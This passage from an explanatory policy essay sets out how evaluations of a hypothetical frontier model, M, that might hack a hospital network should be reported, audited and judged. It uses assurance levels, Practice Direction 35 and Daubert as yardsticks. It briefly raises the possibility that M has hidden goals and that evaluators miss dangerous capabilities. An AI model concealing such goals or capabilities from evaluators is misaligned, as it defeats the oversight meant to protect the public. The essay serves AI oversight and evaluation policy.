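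The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. Suppose M breaks into the practice network in 2 of 40 attempts, and each attempt costs £300. The success rate is only 5%, but one break-in costs an attacker £6,000 on average, much less than a criminal could hope to get by paralysing a hospital.

These are one company's recommendations, and nobody enforces them. They also don't cover claims about a model's own aims, so they would not help an evaluator show that M has no hidden goals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives government-backed advice, but it covers automated tests and leaves out agent testing and red teaming, the two kinds that matter most for M.

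### The report

A good report makes clear how widely its conclusion applies. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and where its results apply. OpenAI recommends that they also report the exact system tested, the limits on tokens, time and attempts, and the elicitation methods.

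Kalkar and colleagues want reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess. They argue that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding. Otherwise, M's developer could withhold the logs that might reveal an attack, and the evaluator's failure to find one would count in M's favour.

They also propose different versions for different readers. The developer, the oversight body, and any regulator or court that needed to order corrections would receive everything. The public would get a shorter statement of the result, the conditions under which it holds, and its limits. For M, the regulator could then read the steps of a working attack without those steps being made public.

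Readers also need to know how much an evaluator took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but at the higher levels they take less on trust and examine the whole company as well as its models.

| Level | What an auditor could conclude | What an auditor could not conclude |
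|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: audit of one system over a limited time | This version of M stayed below the threshold in these tests, if the developer's information is accurate | That the developer withheld nothing important, or manages M safely inside the company |
| AAL-2: more non-public information and company-wide risks | The developer's claims about M and its handling of M fit the internal evidence examined | That the evidence examined was complete |
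| AAL-3: few assumptions, covering the full range of systems and processes | The claims hold up across the company with little reliance on its word | That serious deception is impossible |
| AAL-4: continuous checks designed to withstand deception | The developer has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | That M lacks an ability that nobody has discovered |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, as a starting point for the most capable AI in general, and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Brundage leads AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a related pilot of secure access to non-public information.

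Even AAL-4 would do more to check the developer's honesty than to check how well M's capabilities had been elicited. If the developer had never found the attack that works, an auditor could verify everything the developer had said and still be wrong about M. The regulator should therefore ask for both an assurance level and an access level, and still require a strong attempt to break into the network.

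### Two tests from the courts

Courts have rules for deciding what makes expert evidence fit to use. These rules do not bind an AI regulator, which would have to adopt them itself.

In England, the Ministry of Justice's practice direction supplementing Part 35 sets out what a civil expert's report must contain. The report must state the expert's instructions, say who ran each test, list the literature the expert relied on, and distinguish facts the expert knows personally from facts that others supplied. Where experts could reasonably disagree, it must summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for the expert's own view. It must also include any qualification the opinion needs. The expert signs a statement of truth and risks contempt proceedings for signing a false one without honestly believing it. An expert who changes their mind on an important point must tell all the parties without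 delay.

American federal courts put more weight on whether the expert's method works. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, two families claimed that an anti-nausea drug taken in pregnancy had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that trial judges must check that scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. It suggested that judges ask:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
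- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- what its known or potential error rate is
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

A method can pass without satisfying every item on the list. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the court, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

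Suppose M's developer hires an evaluator for ten business days. The evaluator uses one harness, sees M fail in all twenty of its attacks on the practice network, and reports that M is below the threshold. The token limit is in an appendix.

| Test | Requirement | How the report on M does |
|---|---|---|
| Practice Direction 35 | Separate first-hand facts from those others supplied | Partly: the evaluator saw the attacks fail, but took the developer's word that it had the version going on sale |
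| Practice Direction 35 | Give the range of opinion | Fails: the report does not mention that other evaluators might choose another harness or scoring rule |
| Practice Direction 35 | Qualify the opinion where necessary | Fails: the token limit is in the appendix, but the conclusion ignores it |
| Practice Direction 35 | Include a statement of truth | Fails: the evaluator signed none, and nobody could punish a false one as contempt |
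| Rule 702 | Sufficient data | Doubtful: twenty failures leave a success rate of up to about 14% possible |
| *Daubert* | A tested method | Partly: others could repeat the attacks, but nobody has compared the practice network with real ones |
| *Daubert* | A known error rate | Fails |
| *Daubert* | Standards that control the method | Weak: the standards are voluntary and leave most choices open |
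| *Daubert* | General acceptance | Weak: UK AISI, which does this work, has said the science is too young to certify a system as safe |

The evaluator could correct most of the Practice Direction 35 failures by rewriting the report. The *Daubert* failures are more serious because only new experiments can correct them. Even an honest evaluator who disclosed everything could be relying on a method whose accuracy is unknown.

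The missing error rate matters most. Suppose one model in ten is above the threshold and evaluators wrongly accuse 10% of the others. If evaluators miss 20% of dangerous models, a clean report lowers the chance that M is dangerous from 10% to about 2.4%. If they miss 80%, the chance falls only to 9%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from the report. The wording of the report could be the same in both cases. Nobody appears to have measured the error rate of evaluators looking for hacking ability on anything like the scale of the fingerprint tests.

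A report that M did take over the network would do much better under either test, because the error rate of the search would hardly matter once others had repeated the attack.

A regulator that excludes unreliable evidence must therefore also decide who bears the burden of proof. If M can go on sale unless someone proves it dangerous, excluding a weak clean report changes nothing, and a strict test of the opposing evaluator's evidence makes a miss more likely. If the developer must first show that M is below the threshold, excluding the report keeps M off the market and gives the developer a reason to pay for validation. Rule 702 works well for M only if the developer bears that burden. Judges also have an alternative to exclusion, since the Supreme Court noted in *Daubert* that cross-examination and contrary evidence are the usual ways to attack shaky but admissible evidence.

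### Immature methods and small evaluators

Critics can object that strict standards would freeze methods that are still developing. A regulator that had written SWE-bench Verified into its rules in 2025, for example, would soon have been requiring a test that OpenAI had abandoned. NIST, the American standards institute, seems to share the concern. Its planned draft for a testing standard offers a general framework rather than specific instructions because AI testing methods are still changing so much.

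Standards should regulate what an evaluator must demonstrate and leave the choice of tools open. ISO/IEC 17025, for example, requires a laboratory to show that its method for measuring lead works, but does not specify which instrument to use. Similarly, an AI evaluator could switch to a better harness at any time, provided that it tested the harness and reported the change.

This reply has limits, because validation takes time. An evaluator might spend six months validating a harness on models that M has already surpassed. Kalkar and colleagues would enforce the requirements that evaluators can already meet and phase in the rest as methods mature. In the meantime, evaluators would have to disclose when no validated method exists. For M, the regulator could require declarations of interest, access records and full logs now, and error rates once enough planted models exist to measure them.

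Strict standards could also drive out small evaluators. A small non-profit may not be able to afford accreditation, secure offices and specialist staff. A large consultancy could, but it is also more likely to have other business with developers. The standards might then exclude the evaluators with the fewest conflicts of interest.

Kalkar and colleagues propose scaling the paperwork to an evaluator's size. A small evaluator could keep detailed protocols and declare its interests instead of employing a compliance team. Several small evaluators could work together under one that remained accountable, and grants could help new evaluators start. Adan and colleagues suggest that joint testing programmes give each participant model access and computing power directly, so that none has to rely on the leading participant's platform.

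The regulator can pay for the proficiency test to spare small evaluators the cost, but it should not relax the test, since a small evaluator's miss would harm the hospital's patients as much as a large one's.

### What a joint evaluator needs most

The English practice direction tells courts to consider several factors before appointing a single joint expert, including cost, the importance and complexity of the issue, and whether it belongs to "a substantially established area of knowledge" or is likely to produce a range of opinion. Testing whether M refuses standard harmful requests might belong to an established area, but finding the most that M can do does not. A regulator that uses a joint evaluator to find M's limits therefore needs stricter standards to compensate for the lack of an opposing evaluator.

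The first standard concerns selection, because both clients may want an evaluator who avoids trouble. Kalkar and colleagues propose that one body decide which evaluators qualify, while a separate fund collects fees from companies, assigns the evaluators and pays them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help run the fund. This is closer to the system in Gujarat, with its random assignment and central pool, than to a choice agreed by the developer and the regulator. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessment, recommend rotating evaluators, because repeated work for one developer can breed familiarity. Each new evaluator must learn how to run the developer's models, so the outgoing one should hand over its harness and notes.

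The report should disclose the clients' instructions, because readers would otherwise not know what the clients agreed to leave out. If the clients compromised, for example on a token limit, the report should state what each first asked for and why it changed its position.

Outside proficiency tests matter most, because a joint evaluator has no opponent to expose what it misses. Kalkar and colleagues also propose setting aside part of the fund for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

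### What a contested evaluation needs most

When two evaluators oppose each other, the regulator can rely less on their neutrality, but it must make sure that each can test the other's claims. This first requires equal access. If the developer's evaluator has AL3 and the challenger has AL1, the challenger can't train M on a correct example or read the internal test reports, so its failure to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists. Both should receive the same versions of M on the same day, and if one loses access, the evaluation period should pause for both.

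Shared logs let each side check how the other reached its result. Each evaluator could deposit its complete logs with the regulator before seeing the other's report, so that neither could drop inconvenient runs in response. The developer shouldn't hold the only copy. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence.

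The challenger also needs funding that does not depend on either side's goodwill, which a deposit from the developer could provide. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can already order an independent review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. The regulator would have to set the budget, because a developer that controlled it could provide enough money to read the report but not enough to run the model.

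None of this helps a regulator that can't tell which evaluator is right. English courts can appoint an assessor to advise the judge. The court normally names the assessor at least 21 days before the appointment, and each party has seven days to object. The parties receive copies of the assessor's reports, but nobody can question the assessor in court. For M, that would let one adviser decide a technical dispute without the scrutiny that both evaluators faced. The regulator should let each side respond to the adviser's written opinion before deciding, and should test its advisers on disputes with known answers, as it tests the evaluators.
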